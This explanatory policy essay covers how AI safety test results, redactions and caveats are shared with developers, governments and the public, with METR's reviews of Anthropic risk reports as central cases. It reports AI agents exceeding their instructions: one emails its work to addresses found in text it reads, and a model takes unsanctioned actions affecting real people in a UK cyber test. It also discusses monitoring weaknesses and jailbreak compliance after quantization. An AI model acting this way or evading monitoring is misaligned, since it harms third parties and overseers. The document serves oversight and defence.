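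CAISI's other way of telling people about faults is to publish reports, which it apparently stopped doing in June 2026. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing The Wall Street Journal, named National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of the officials who told CAISI to stop. CAISI was expected to keep evaluating models internally. Senator Budd's office (2026) released a letter urging the White House to let CAISI publish, on the grounds that its research helps developers of models and tests. In August, Khanna (2026) asked the Commerce Department to justify the reported block on publication, the reported removal of documents about the testing agreements, and the ousting of two CAISI leaders.

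A developer with an agreement may hardly notice the change, because CAISI can still send it results privately. Contractors who tune someone else's weights and engineers on isolated networks lose more, because they have no agreement and could have copied a public report.

### Assessments shared "as appropriate"

On June 2, a month after the agreements, President Trump gave the intelligence side of government a larger role. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), or Executive Order 14409, directs the Treasury, NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA to develop a classified process for measuring AI models' advanced cyber capabilities. Models above a certain threshold become "covered frontier models". The agencies are to share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

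Those two words leave a developer with no right to its own model's result. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) says that developers may or may not learn of an assessment. It is also unclear who decides. The order gives "such a determination" to NSA's director, but the phrase could refer to either the designation of models or the sharing of assessments, since both come before it. Senator Budd's office reads it as power over sharing, while Defense One mentions only the power to decide which models are covered.

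The order also called for a voluntary framework under which developers can ask the government whether a model is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days before release to other "trusted partners", and help choose those partners. The order rules out a mandatory licence. But a company that declines to hand over a model still can't "decline the label", as Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute wrote on X.

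Information moves more readily from developers to the government than back. The Congressional Research Service expects that participating companies may face more probing questions about model architecture, training data and red-teaming results. Developers get confidentiality and nondisclosure protections for what they submit, but they are not guaranteed a report in return.

The process would also miss most of the faults that matter to an intelligence analyst. It measures how good a model is at hacking, mainly before release. Invented place names and unwanted emails are reliability problems that may appear only after months of use. The order also creates a clearinghouse where government and industry coordinate finding and fixing software vulnerabilities, but it gives the clearinghouse no explicit role in collecting reports of a model's own misbehaviour. Extending the clearinghouse to such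 reports might be easier than building a new body.

### The framework that nobody outside may read

The administration finished the framework around its August 1 deadline and kept it private. The order does not require publication. On August 4, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cited three sources as saying that only participating companies would see the details. Later that month, Defense One reported that the White House had told major developers the testing programme would exclude open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The text was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News (2026), and on October 13, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

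Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework and related records under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7. On September 1 it sued the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, and the Commerce and Treasury departments (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In a motion, it asked the court to order a full search by September 15 and the release of all non-exempt records by September 30, with an index justifying anything withheld (Protect Democracy, 2026).

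The first release, in mid-September, ran to 132 pages, nearly all of them redacted, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). The pages showed that two senior officials, Michael Kratsios and Ethan Klein, were part of the discussions, but revealed little else.

On October 30 the government withheld the framework itself. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that it did so despite an agreement with Protect Democracy in September. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the index that came with the refusal, which covers 60 pages:

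- The framework is seven pages long and dated July 31. The government withheld it under exemptions for national security, for information protected by another law, and for internal deliberations and legal advice.
- A seven-page draft of the executive order, dated May 24, is the government's record on legal authority.
- The other 28 records are messages to AI companies, sent between June 25 and September 17, identifying trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model.

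Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these grounds. On December 6, VandeHei (2026) wrote in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the arrangement was still hidden and stricter than the public knew, and that the administration had rejected or pulled back several unreleased models. VandeHei names no source for this account, which does not fit easily with an order that rules out mandatory licensing.

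The index shows that a final framework exists, how long it is, and that the government was naming trusted partners five weeks before finishing it, even though every page behind the index is secret. It lists no record that sets out the terms of joining GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse whose terms Protect Democracy had requested. A signed index of safety records could list "failure report, agent model 4.1, 3 pages, withheld" without revealing the failure, so the developer would know what to ask for.

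### Does the secrecy make the tests better or worse?

Secrecy has benefits for tests of hacking ability. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* accepts that detailed public benchmarks could help malicious actors evaluate and improve their own systems. A developer that knew the exact questions could also train its model on them, deliberately or by accident, which would make the score less meaningful. Results can also warrant secrecy. VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told NSA and CAISI of unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work.

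The critics' main objection is that mistakes could go uncaught. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside party with technical expertise can catch errors. Tech Policy Press's *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* adds that people can't easily contest a decision whose reasons they can't see. Neither gives an example of a wrong assessment, but an outsider could hardly have found one when the tests are classified, so the absence of known errors is poor evidence that the tests are sound.

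Testing errors are plausible, since even scores on public benchmarks often differ from one tester to another. If NSA ran a model with the wrong system prompt, the developer would be most likely to notice, but it may not receive the result. Later readers would also have trouble catching the error because, according to Campus Technology, customers won't know which tests the government ran or what counted as a pass. An engineer on an isolated network who read "passed government testing" would not know the configuration, the method or what was left untested.

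As a compromise, the Federation of American Scientists proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluation standards while cleared federal agencies keep the final decision. The centres have secure facilities and experience with the same agencies, and AI developers don't fund them. The arrangement would take some time, but it answers the critics' best argument without showing the tests to an adversary. It wouldn't by itself get the results to the developer.

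The case for secrecy is weaker for the framework than for the benchmark. Companies, contractors and allied governments need to know how the process works, and it can be described without including any test questions. In August, five Democratic senators asked for an unclassified account with a classified annex if necessary, which is a reasonable way to divide the material. The government says disclosing what it withheld on national security grounds could cause grave damage. Outsiders can't judge that claim from a title and a page count, but a court could examine the seven pages in private.

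### Four ways to tell the developer

An agency that wants the developer to know about the email fault has several channels, and it can use more than one. Here is what each might carry, with invented wording:

| Channel | Content | Readers |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared developer staff | The complete logs of all 30 failures | A few employees with the right access |
| Sanitised version | "With email connected, the agent sometimes sent its work to addresses in the text it was reading" | The developer's safety team, if the text is unclassified |
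| Test method without results | 50 invented documents that contain email addresses, with scoring rules | Any engineer at the developer |
| Bare notice | "Do not rely on the filter when email is connected" | Anyone the agency chooses |

Cleared staff can see the most, though they are also the most restricted in what they can repeat. An engineer who reads the logs in a secure room can ask the unit questions and suggest a local fix the same day. But the people who retrain the model mostly work elsewhere and lack clearances. The engineer can't describe the reports to them, and even a sudden request to test email addresses might reveal something classified. The security office would have to agree in advance on what the engineer may say outside.

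Intelligence agencies already have a procedure for producing sanitised versions of restricted reports, which they call tearlines. Intelligence Community Directive 209 describes a tearline as a portion of a report that gives the substance of a more restricted one without identifying sensitive sources, methods or operations. The name comes from a line on the page, because a reader could tear off the shareable part below it. Analysts write tearlines to share intelligence with police forces, allies and others who may not see the full report.

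The tearline procedure was designed for intelligence, but it extends fairly well to software faults, since a developer rarely needs to know who wrote the report that confused the agent. A tearline may still be classified, though at a lower level, in which case an engineer without a clearance can't read it. Someone who knows the model should also check the wording, because a sanitised version can mislead. The best time to write the tearline is when the unit records the failure, while the tester still remembers which details mattered.

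The agency can avoid releasing any result by sending the developer a test method. It supplies a set of invented documents, which the developer runs on its own copy of the model. If these trigger the failure as often as the real reports did, running 50 of them gives the developer a 98% chance of seeing it at least once. If the failure appears, the developer has its own evidence, and its whole engineering team can work on the problem. The developer must use the same configuration as the agency, so the method has to specify that email is connected and the filter is on.

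The choice of test can still reveal what the agency is worried about. Mixing the 50 documents with several hundred others on unrelated faults would make that concern harder to guess. The approach works better for ordinary reliability failures than for NSA's cyber benchmark, where the test questions are secret.

A bare notice is the fastest channel and the least informative. The government seems to use something like it. According to VandeHei, the administration asked the companies to pause their work on encryption when they reported progress, and it is unclear whether all of them did. Such a request can be enough when the developer already knows what the problem is, but it is much less useful when only the government has seen the evidence.

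The Mythos episode of June 2026 may be an example of the second situation. Senator Mark Warner said on June 11 that NSA's head, General Joshua Rudd, had told him the model broke into almost all of "our classified systems" within hours. International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours* notes that no agency has publicly confirmed this. Chomsky, in *U.S. limits access to advanced Anthropic AI models*, writes that it reportedly happened in controlled tests. On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend exports of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 and keep foreign nationals from using them. Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026), citing Reuters, describes a letter about the risks of cyberattacks and of use by Chinese and Russian intelligence services. It is unclear from public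 accounts whether Anthropic received the test results. If it didn't, the government ordered the company to act on a finding its engineers couldn't study.

A useful notice therefore needs at least the model version, the affected component, the severity and a contact who can tell a cleared employee more. The unit could send one the day it finds the email fault, show the logs to a cleared engineer the following week, and release the invented documents once reviewers have approved them. If the developer reproduces the failure, it can write its own unclassified safety caveat and send it to every customer that runs agent model 4.1, including agencies the intelligence unit doesn't know about.

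## What is lost when only a summary crosses the boundary?

The bare notice about the email fault was short because its author had secrets to keep. Most summaries are short for more ordinary reasons, such as a delivery form with only one line for test results, or an official with a dozen other installations to approve. A summary is adequate if readers would make the same decisions with the full record. One way to test a summary is to keep shortening the record until somebody's decision changes.

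### The 400-task record at three lengths

An honest person in a hurry might cut the full record for agent model 4.1 down like this:

| Length | Text |
|---|---|
| Paragraph | "In March 2026 the developer tested agent model 4.1 on 400 office tasks. With the safety filter on, the agent exceeded its instructions in 1.5% of tasks. With the filter off, it did so in 11%." |
| Sentence | "In developer testing, agent model 4.1 exceeded its instructions in 1.5% of tasks." |
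| Word | "Passed" |

Every statement in the paragraph is true, but it omits that the agent had no tools when the filter was on. An intelligence unit that wants to use tools with the filter on would assume a 1.5% failure rate, expect 15 failures in 1,000 tasks a day, and set aside two and a half hours of staff time to investigate them. When the unit with the email fault tried that combination on its own tasks, the agent failed in 7.5% of them. At that rate, 1,000 tasks a day would produce 75 failures, which would take twelve and a half hours to investigate. The full record would have shown that nobody had tested this configuration.

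The paragraph also omits the interval of 0.7% to 3.2%. A manager who copies the tested configuration exactly and expects 15 failures a day could see 32, and might spend a week looking for a fault in the installation.

The sentence leaves out the worse result. Suppose a purchasing office is comparing agent model 4.1 with a rival that exceeded its instructions in 4% of similar tasks, with tools connected and no filter. Agent model 4.1 looks better at 1.5%, but it failed in 11% of tasks under the rival's conditions. If the office plans to connect tools and can't run the developer's filter on its isolated network, it will buy the agent that fails nearly three times as often.

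A summary that says only "passed" implies that the 400-task test had a pass mark, which it didn't. The full record states that nobody tested the agent on hostile instructions, but the summary leaves this out. An official who reads only the summary may have to decide whether the agent can process intercepted messages, some of them written by people who want to misdirect it. The official can't tell whether the agent handled hostile instructions safely or was never tested on them, and so has no reason to ask for a local test first.

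A summary can also leave out disagreement between reviewers. Two reviewers read every log in the 400-task test. Suppose that, with the filter on, one counted nine more tasks as failures, while the other thought the agent had only been thorough in those nine. The stricter reviewer's total would be 15 of 400, or 3.75%. An office with tight rules on file access might well side with that reviewer, but it can't if the summary contains only the figure both accepted.

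Finally, an official can mistake several summaries of one test for several tests. The developer's model card, the cloud host's briefing, the contractor's delivery note and an agency's approval memo might all give the figure of 1.5%. If the official takes them for four separate tests of 400 tasks each, the interval appears to narrow to between 1.0% and 2.2%, and the worst case appears to fall from 32 failures a day to 22, although nobody has run any extra tasks. The mistake is easy to avoid if every summary includes the digest or serial number of the record it came from, because the official can then see that all four came from the same record.

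### The Iraq white paper

The best-documented case of a classified document losing its caveats on the way to the public is the National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction, which US intelligence agencies completed on October 1, 2002. Three days later they released an unclassified white paper on the same subject, and within another week both houses of Congress had voted to authorise war. Members of Congress could read the classified estimate, but the public had only the white paper.

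The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence compared the two documents in its 2004 *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq*. Among the differences were these:

| Subject | Classified estimate | White paper |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons programmes | "We judge that Iraq has continued" them | "Iraq has continued" them |
| Chemical weapons stockpile | Probably 100 to 500 metric tons, "although we have little specific information" | Probably a few hundred metric tons, with no warning about the lack of information |
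| Biological weapons | Could be delivered by bombs, missiles, sprayers or covert operatives | The same list, with "including potentially against the US Homeland" added |
| Drones | Air Force intelligence disputed that their main purpose was to deliver chemical or biological weapons | No dissent |
| Aluminium tubes | Named the agencies that doubted a nuclear purpose | "Some" specialists doubted it |

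The committee concluded that the agencies had misrepresented their judgments to the public by removing the qualifications. The last row shows how much it can matter to name the dissenters. The Department of Energy, which had the government's leading experts on the centrifuges that the tubes were supposedly for, was one of the doubters. A reader who knew that would have given the dissent far more weight than one who knew only that "some" specialists disagreed.

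The phrase about the US homeland is a different kind of error. It was added to the shorter document and made it more alarming, so someone who checked only for deletions would have missed it.

The case has limits as evidence. Officials had begun work on a white paper months before the estimate, so some of the differences may come from separate drafting rather than shortening. The committee also found that most of the estimate's key judgments were overstated or unsupported by the underlying intelligence. Restoring "we judge" would not have corrected those errors, but it would have made clear to the public that it was reading a judgment, based in places on very little, which is a reason to ask for more evidence before acting.

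### Summaries written by language models

An office with long test reports and few people to read them will be tempted to have a language model summarise them. Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee tested how faithfully language models summarise scientific findings in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (2025). They compared 4,900 summaries from ten models, including ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, LLaMA 3.3 70B and DeepSeek, with the original abstracts and articles from leading science and medical journals.

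A summary can make a conclusion broader than the original through a small change of grammar. Changing "the treatment was effective in this trial" to "the treatment is effective" turns a statement about some patients in the past into one about everyone. A summary can also drop a quantity or turn a finding into a recommendation.

Most of the models overgeneralised even when the prompt asked for accuracy. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B did so in 26% to 73% of cases. Asking for accuracy seems to have made this worse, because the models overgeneralised nearly twice as often as they did after a plain request for a summary. Newer models also tended to do worse than older ones.

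Peters and Chin-Yee then compared the models with human experts who had summarised the same medical articles. The odds of a broad generalisation were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries (95% interval 3.06 to 7.70). When an error is common, the odds ratio is much larger than the ratio of the error rates. If the experts overgeneralised in 30% of their summaries, for example, the models would do so in about 68% of theirs, a little more than double.

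The 400-task record could undergo the same kind of change. "The agent exceeded its instructions in 6 of 400 English office tasks" could easily become "the agent rarely exceeds its instructions", which omits the sample, the language and the type of task. However, Peters and Chin-Yee studied journal prose, and a record with separate boxes for failures and trials may be summarized more accurately. Some of the shifts they counted, such as a change of tense, would not mislead every reader.

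The newest of the ten models in the study came out in early 2025, so the study provides little evidence about the models that agencies began to install in 2026, though o3, the model at Los Alamos, belongs to roughly the same generation as the ones tested. An office can test its own model by asking it to summarize 50 old test records, including some with important gaps, and counting how many of those gaps the summaries mention.

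### What METR saw and the public did not

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows the effect of redaction more directly because it exists in two versions. Anthropic published one in August with some material removed and gave a fuller, private version to METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier AI models. METR then published its opinion of two chapters.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the chapter on models that act against their developer's intentions. They worked only from the private report. Anthropic had the right to veto their review or redact any part of it but did neither. METR made minor changes after hearing the company's comments.

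Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low, but they attributed the low risk mostly to the models' limited capabilities and less to the company's safeguards and training. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

So the withheld examples changed the reasons more than the verdict, and the reasons matter a lot to someone on another network. A low rating based on the model's limited capability may not hold for the next model, and one based on Anthropic's monitoring may not hold on an air-gapped network that Anthropic can't monitor. An engineer who receives only "risk: low" can't tell which reason applies, or which change should prompt a new assessment.

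In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered the chapter on AI that speeds up AI research. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but it thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the wording of the public and private versions. In the public version, Anthropic described a significant speed-up of its research from AI, but one that was still short of a doubling. In the private version, the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative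 than "less than two".

The same information is lost when a failure rate is reported without its interval. Anyone judging from the public sentence whether the speed-up had reached two would have said no, while a reader of the private version would have said "possibly".

METR also did its own study of the acceleration. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

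METR was allowed to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. It published a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Bot Mutiny reports that the withheld material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR adds that much of this evidence could plausibly be interpreted in more than one way, and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to combine it. Outsiders therefore have to rely on METR's interpretation as well as its facts.

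Anthropic made the redactions mainly for competitive reasons. It told METR that they removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers." According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged on X that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In the August report, another reason for withholding specific weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring was to keep them out of search indexes and training data. Presumably, a future model could otherwise learn from them how to evade monitoring.

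These are reasonable grounds for withholding details from the public, but weaker grounds for withholding them from a reader who can keep a secret. Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons business committee, asked for the full report in late November. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, declined on the company's behalf on December 4, calling the difficulty of verification "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess." Byrne (2026), in a reply under the same title, asked that day for a confidential copy by December 11. On classified networks, too, people often use a good reason for keeping a document off the internet to keep it from people who are cleared to read it.

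The public conclusion then lost more detail as others repeated it. For well-specified tasks, METR put the likely pace of improvement in Anthropic's models at about twice that of the period from March 2024 to October 2025, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it. At the top of *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), Scripps News describes the company as developing its systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago". This omits the type of task, the range and the original baseline. Bot Mutiny's otherwise careful account includes all three but, unlike Brinsa's, omits that the METR team was not unanimous.

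The word "twice" appears in all of these places and in Anthropic's letter to Byrne. Every instance traces back to one small team's assessment of data that Anthropic supplied.

### Government tests in system cards

System cards often mention tests that a government ran on classified material, but the developer itself may receive little detail about the results. The May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes Anthropic's partnership with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that oversees nuclear weapons. The NNSA had been evaluating Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks since February 2024. Anthropic does not publish the results, and the NNSA gives the company only high-level metrics and guidance to protect sensitive information.

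From that account, a reader cannot recover:

- which build of the model the NNSA tested, and whether its safeguards were on
- how many tasks the testers set, and how hard they tried to get dangerous answers
- the result, or what would have counted as a bad one
- what they left untested
- whether any of them disagreed with the conclusion
- which later changes to the model would make the result out of date

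Here the developer also lacks access to the full record. Its engineers have only a summary, so they could not send the full record with the weights. The NNSA also oversees Los Alamos, so weapons scientists there might be able to get a fuller account of a model's nuclear knowledge from their parent agency than from the company that trained it. It is not publicly known whether anyone has asked for one.

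The high-level guidance has been of some use. Anthropic and the NNSA used a list of risk indicators to build a filter that separates dangerous nuclear conversations from harmless ones, and in August 2025 the company reported about 96% accuracy in preliminary tests. A developer can evidently build a safeguard without seeing the secrets behind it. But the accuracy figure doesn't measure what dangerous nuclear information the model could provide without the filter.

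Government tests can be reported in much more detail when secrecy permits. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) discusses a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic also reports that the institute had deliberately left internet access on and that the model ran without the cyber safeguards the company applies to its general-release models.

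From those numbers, a reader can work out that the rate on this challenge was probably between 11% and 35%. The conditions matter just as much, because leaving one out can make readers too cautious as easily as too trusting. An air-gapped office told only that the model "took unsanctioned actions in a government test" might reject it over behaviour that depended on an internet connection, or assume that the usual safeguards had been on and had failed.

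The comparison is slightly unfair to the nuclear account. The institute had already published its own report of the incident in August, so Anthropic had little left to withhold, and a failed cyber test is less sensitive than a list of weapons questions. But several of the details missing from the nuclear account, such as the model build, the state of the safeguards and the date, reveal nothing about how to make a bomb.

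### Compulsory fields in every summary

A summary of the 400-task record can be short without causing the wrong decisions described above. Here is one in about 60 words:

"This summary covers Agent model 4.1, whose digest is attached. The developer ran one test in March 2026, using 400 English office tasks with cooperative users. With the filter on and no tools, the model failed 6 tasks (estimated failure rate 0.7% to 3.2%). With the filter off and tools on, it failed 44 (8.3% to 14.4%). Reviewers disagreed on nine further tasks. The developer did not test tools with the filter on, hostile instructions or other languages. The results no longer apply if the weights, prompt, filter or tools change. The failure logs have been removed."

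No author should be able to leave out of a summary the configuration, the number of trials, the uncertainty interval, what nobody tested, any dissent or the identity of the source record. A summary with these fields is less pleasant to read than "passed", but it takes only about twenty seconds.

The best evidence that rules about what a summary must contain can work comes from medicine. In 2008 the CONSORT group, which sets reporting standards for clinical trials, published a checklist of what a trial's abstract should contain. *Effect of editors' implementation of CONSORT guidelines on the reporting of abstracts in high impact medical journals* (Sally Hopewell and colleagues, 2012) tracked five leading medical journals. Reporting improved at the journals whose editors actively enforced the checklist, but did not improve comparably where editors only recommended it or did nothing. An agency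 that wants complete summaries should therefore be ready to send incomplete ones back.

An unclassified summary of a secret estimate can keep both its uncertainty and its dissent. US intelligence agencies changed their practice after Iraq. When they released the main findings of an estimate on Iran's nuclear programme in 2007, they included a page explaining terms such as "high confidence". They also named two dissenters, the Department of Energy and the National Intelligence Council, which had only moderate confidence that Iran had halted its entire weapons programme.

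Readers still misunderstood, because much of the public debate focused on the opening statement that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in 2003. A footnote explained that "nuclear weapons programme" meant weapon design and covert uranium work, and excluded Iran's declared uranium enrichment, which was continuing. A compulsory field has to appear next to the claim it qualifies, since a busy reader may stop after the first line.

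### A visible mark for each removal

When a report marks its redactions, readers at least know that something is missing. METR now puts a redaction statement at the top of its reports. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the text notes. After METR evaluated GPT-5, Sato, a METR staff member, listed the removals in a LessWrong comment: details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report to OpenAI. Sato wrote that none of them had affected METR's conclusions.

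These statements separate removals readers can ignore from those that should lower their confidence. They also give outsiders something to ask for. Byrne could request the missing parts of the November assessment because METR had disclosed that they existed. So far the statements have led to a question, a refusal and a second question, but no evidence has come out.

Redaction marks work poorly when an author rewrites a passage instead of cutting it. Nobody would put a black bar where "we judge" used to be, and marking deletions would not have shown that the white paper added a phrase about the US homeland. METR also found that some of Anthropic's redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid. On a classified network, the same problem could force reviewers to use a label as vague as "one condition removed", though even that would stop an engineer from treating the rest as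 complete.

When evidence is left out of a document from the start, there is no redaction to show readers that something is missing. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which covers Anthropic's February report, METR had no specific redactions to consider, and it did not assess whether the company was right to leave out non-public evidence.

### A reviewer who has read everything

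A reviewer with access to the full record can compare it with the summary and state publicly whether the summary misleads. The reviewer doesn't have to reveal what is missing, so this is the only one of the remedies that can deal with rewording, additions and secret conditions alike.

METR has tested the idea several times in its work for Anthropic. In a pilot review, METR (2025) read both redacted and unredacted drafts of a report on sabotage by AI models and commented on the redactions, which led to several revisions of both the report and the review. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR saw the full text, including five passages missing from the public version, and judged the evidence to be generally clear. Readers can learn more from a reviewer who sometimes approves than from one who always complains.

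The clearest correction came in May 2026, when METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one in summarising a staff survey about its model's abilities. This is a real case of "not tested" being read as "safe" in a risk report. METR accepted the report's conclusion that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence from elsewhere, and it judged the report's own evidence inadequate. It also published an updated review in anticipation of changes to the public version. An outsider who had only the totals could not have spotted the missing answer.

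These reviews have shown that a reader with more access can find errors and overconfident wording, and that a company will sometimes revise its text in response. They don't show that the public made better decisions afterwards.

They also depend on the reviewer's independence. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) disputes that METR is independent, arguing that it has too few staff, close social ties to people at AI companies, and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has been open about some of this. According to Bot Mutiny, it disclosed that criticizing redactions could affect its future access and that a member of the November team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic. But METR still published findings that were awkward for Anthropic, including a statement about how much had been redacted. Gyges's criticism is a better reason to give reviewers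 a secure position than to stop using them.

Anthropic has also tried an AI reviewer. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company gave Claude internal access and asked whether the draft August report omitted or over-redacted anything. A model could do similar work on a classified network, where cleared human reviewers are scarce, and could quickly compare every number in a summary with the record. Given what Peters and Chin-Yee found, an agency should first check that the model catches deliberately planted omissions.

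For a classified transfer, the reviewer needs clearance for the full record and should not report to the developer, the unit that wants the model or the office that makes the redactions. The published statement could be a single unclassified line. Most importantly, the reviewer should be asked, "Would someone who read only this summary connect the agent to email with the filter on, and would they still do it after reading the full record?" If the reviewer were asked only whether the summary is accurate, the 400-task paragraph would pass, because every statement in it is true.

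## Do the safety caveats stay true after the model arrives?

Even a full record with an honest summary describes the model only as it was on the day of the test. The record goes out of date if somebody changes the model or its configuration, or if testers learn something they didn't know when they wrote it.

A model on an isolated network doesn't change by itself. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), deployed Claude models are static, and an update means training a new model to replace the old one. When the Pentagon argued that year that Claude might "drift", Anthropic answered with evidence that the government did not rebut. So if nobody changes agent model 4.1 or its configuration, the figure of 6 failures in 400 English office tasks is still as accurate as it was in March. But the people who install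 a model often have good reasons to change it or its configuration.

### Fine-tuning

Suppose a contractor fine-tunes agent model 4.1 (trains it a little further on new examples) to write reports in the agency's format. This can weaken the model's refusals even if the examples are harmless. Researchers have known this since 2023, and *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites several studies in which 100 harmless examples did severe damage.

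Newer experiments suggest the damage is hard to predict. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) measured how often small models complied with harmful requests before and after one pass through harmless training data in various languages. For Google's Gemma-3-1B, compliance rose sharply after training in every language except Irish, and often doubled. The effect differed in other models.

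Whether a fine-tuned model looks safer or less safe than the original can depend on the test, so a contractor who ran only one benchmark could honestly report an improvement and miss a decline on another. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), a Llama model with eight billion parameters, fine-tuned on school mathematics, gave fewer harmful answers than the original on one benchmark and more on another.

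This kind of tuning takes little effort. *Lost in Refusal* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on 1,800 examples took about 78 minutes on an Apple laptop. It recommends repeating the safety evaluation in every language the model will serve, including languages absent from the new training data. A contractor who tunes the agent on English reports should therefore retest it in Persian too. The paper also suggests mixing the original model's refusals into the training data, then checking whether the model has started to refuse harmless requests.

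These experiments used small models. A frontier model may react less, or just differently.

### Lower precision

Quantizing agent model 4.1 by rounding each weight from 16 bits to 4 would shrink it from 800 gigabytes to about 200 and let it run on a cheaper server. Engineers usually check that the smaller copy still writes well. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested whether that check is enough, using 51 combinations of model and format. In nine of them, the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points while text quality held steady or improved. Seven of the nine used AWQ or GPTQ, two popular 4-bit methods.

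Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, found that 4-bit quantization changed models' safety behaviour in both directions. The original Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of 400 jailbreak prompts (requests written to get past a model's refusals), and its 4-bit copy complied with 34.8%. The copy also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it was not better at spotting harm. The original Qwen2.5-3B continued harmful answers that Kaya had started for it 18.0% of the time, and its 4-bit copy did so 24.2% of the time. A third model showed no significant change.

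Kadadekar tested the same size of Llama 3.2 with AWQ and GPTQ, and the refusal rate for harmful requests was 21 to 23 percentage points lower in those copies. The two studies used different prompts and rounding methods, so their results don't contradict each other, but an engineer who reads "4-bit" on a delivery form can't tell which result to expect. Both studies found small changes with the Q4_K_M format, though Kadadekar still rejected one of six models in it. The largest models in either study had about seven billion parameters.

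Kaya advises comparing each smaller copy with its own original. In the study's 8-bit copies, the graded result changed for 3% to 10% of prompts, but about as often in one direction as the other, so the overall rate barely moved. A change in the overall rate is therefore evidence of a fault, but a few changed answers are not.

### Prompts, tools and safeguards

A new system prompt doesn't change the weights or their digest, so a signature check won't detect it, but it can still have a large effect on safety. *Mind the GAP* (2026) gave six models prompts that encouraged tool use, stressed safety or did neither, and measured how often their tool calls were safe. GPT-5.2's rate ranged from 16% to 73% depending on the prompt, and Claude's from 74% to 95%.

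A stricter prompt may just make the model refuse more requests of every kind. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) found that prompts had more effect on how readily a model refused than on how well it told harmful requests from harmless ones.

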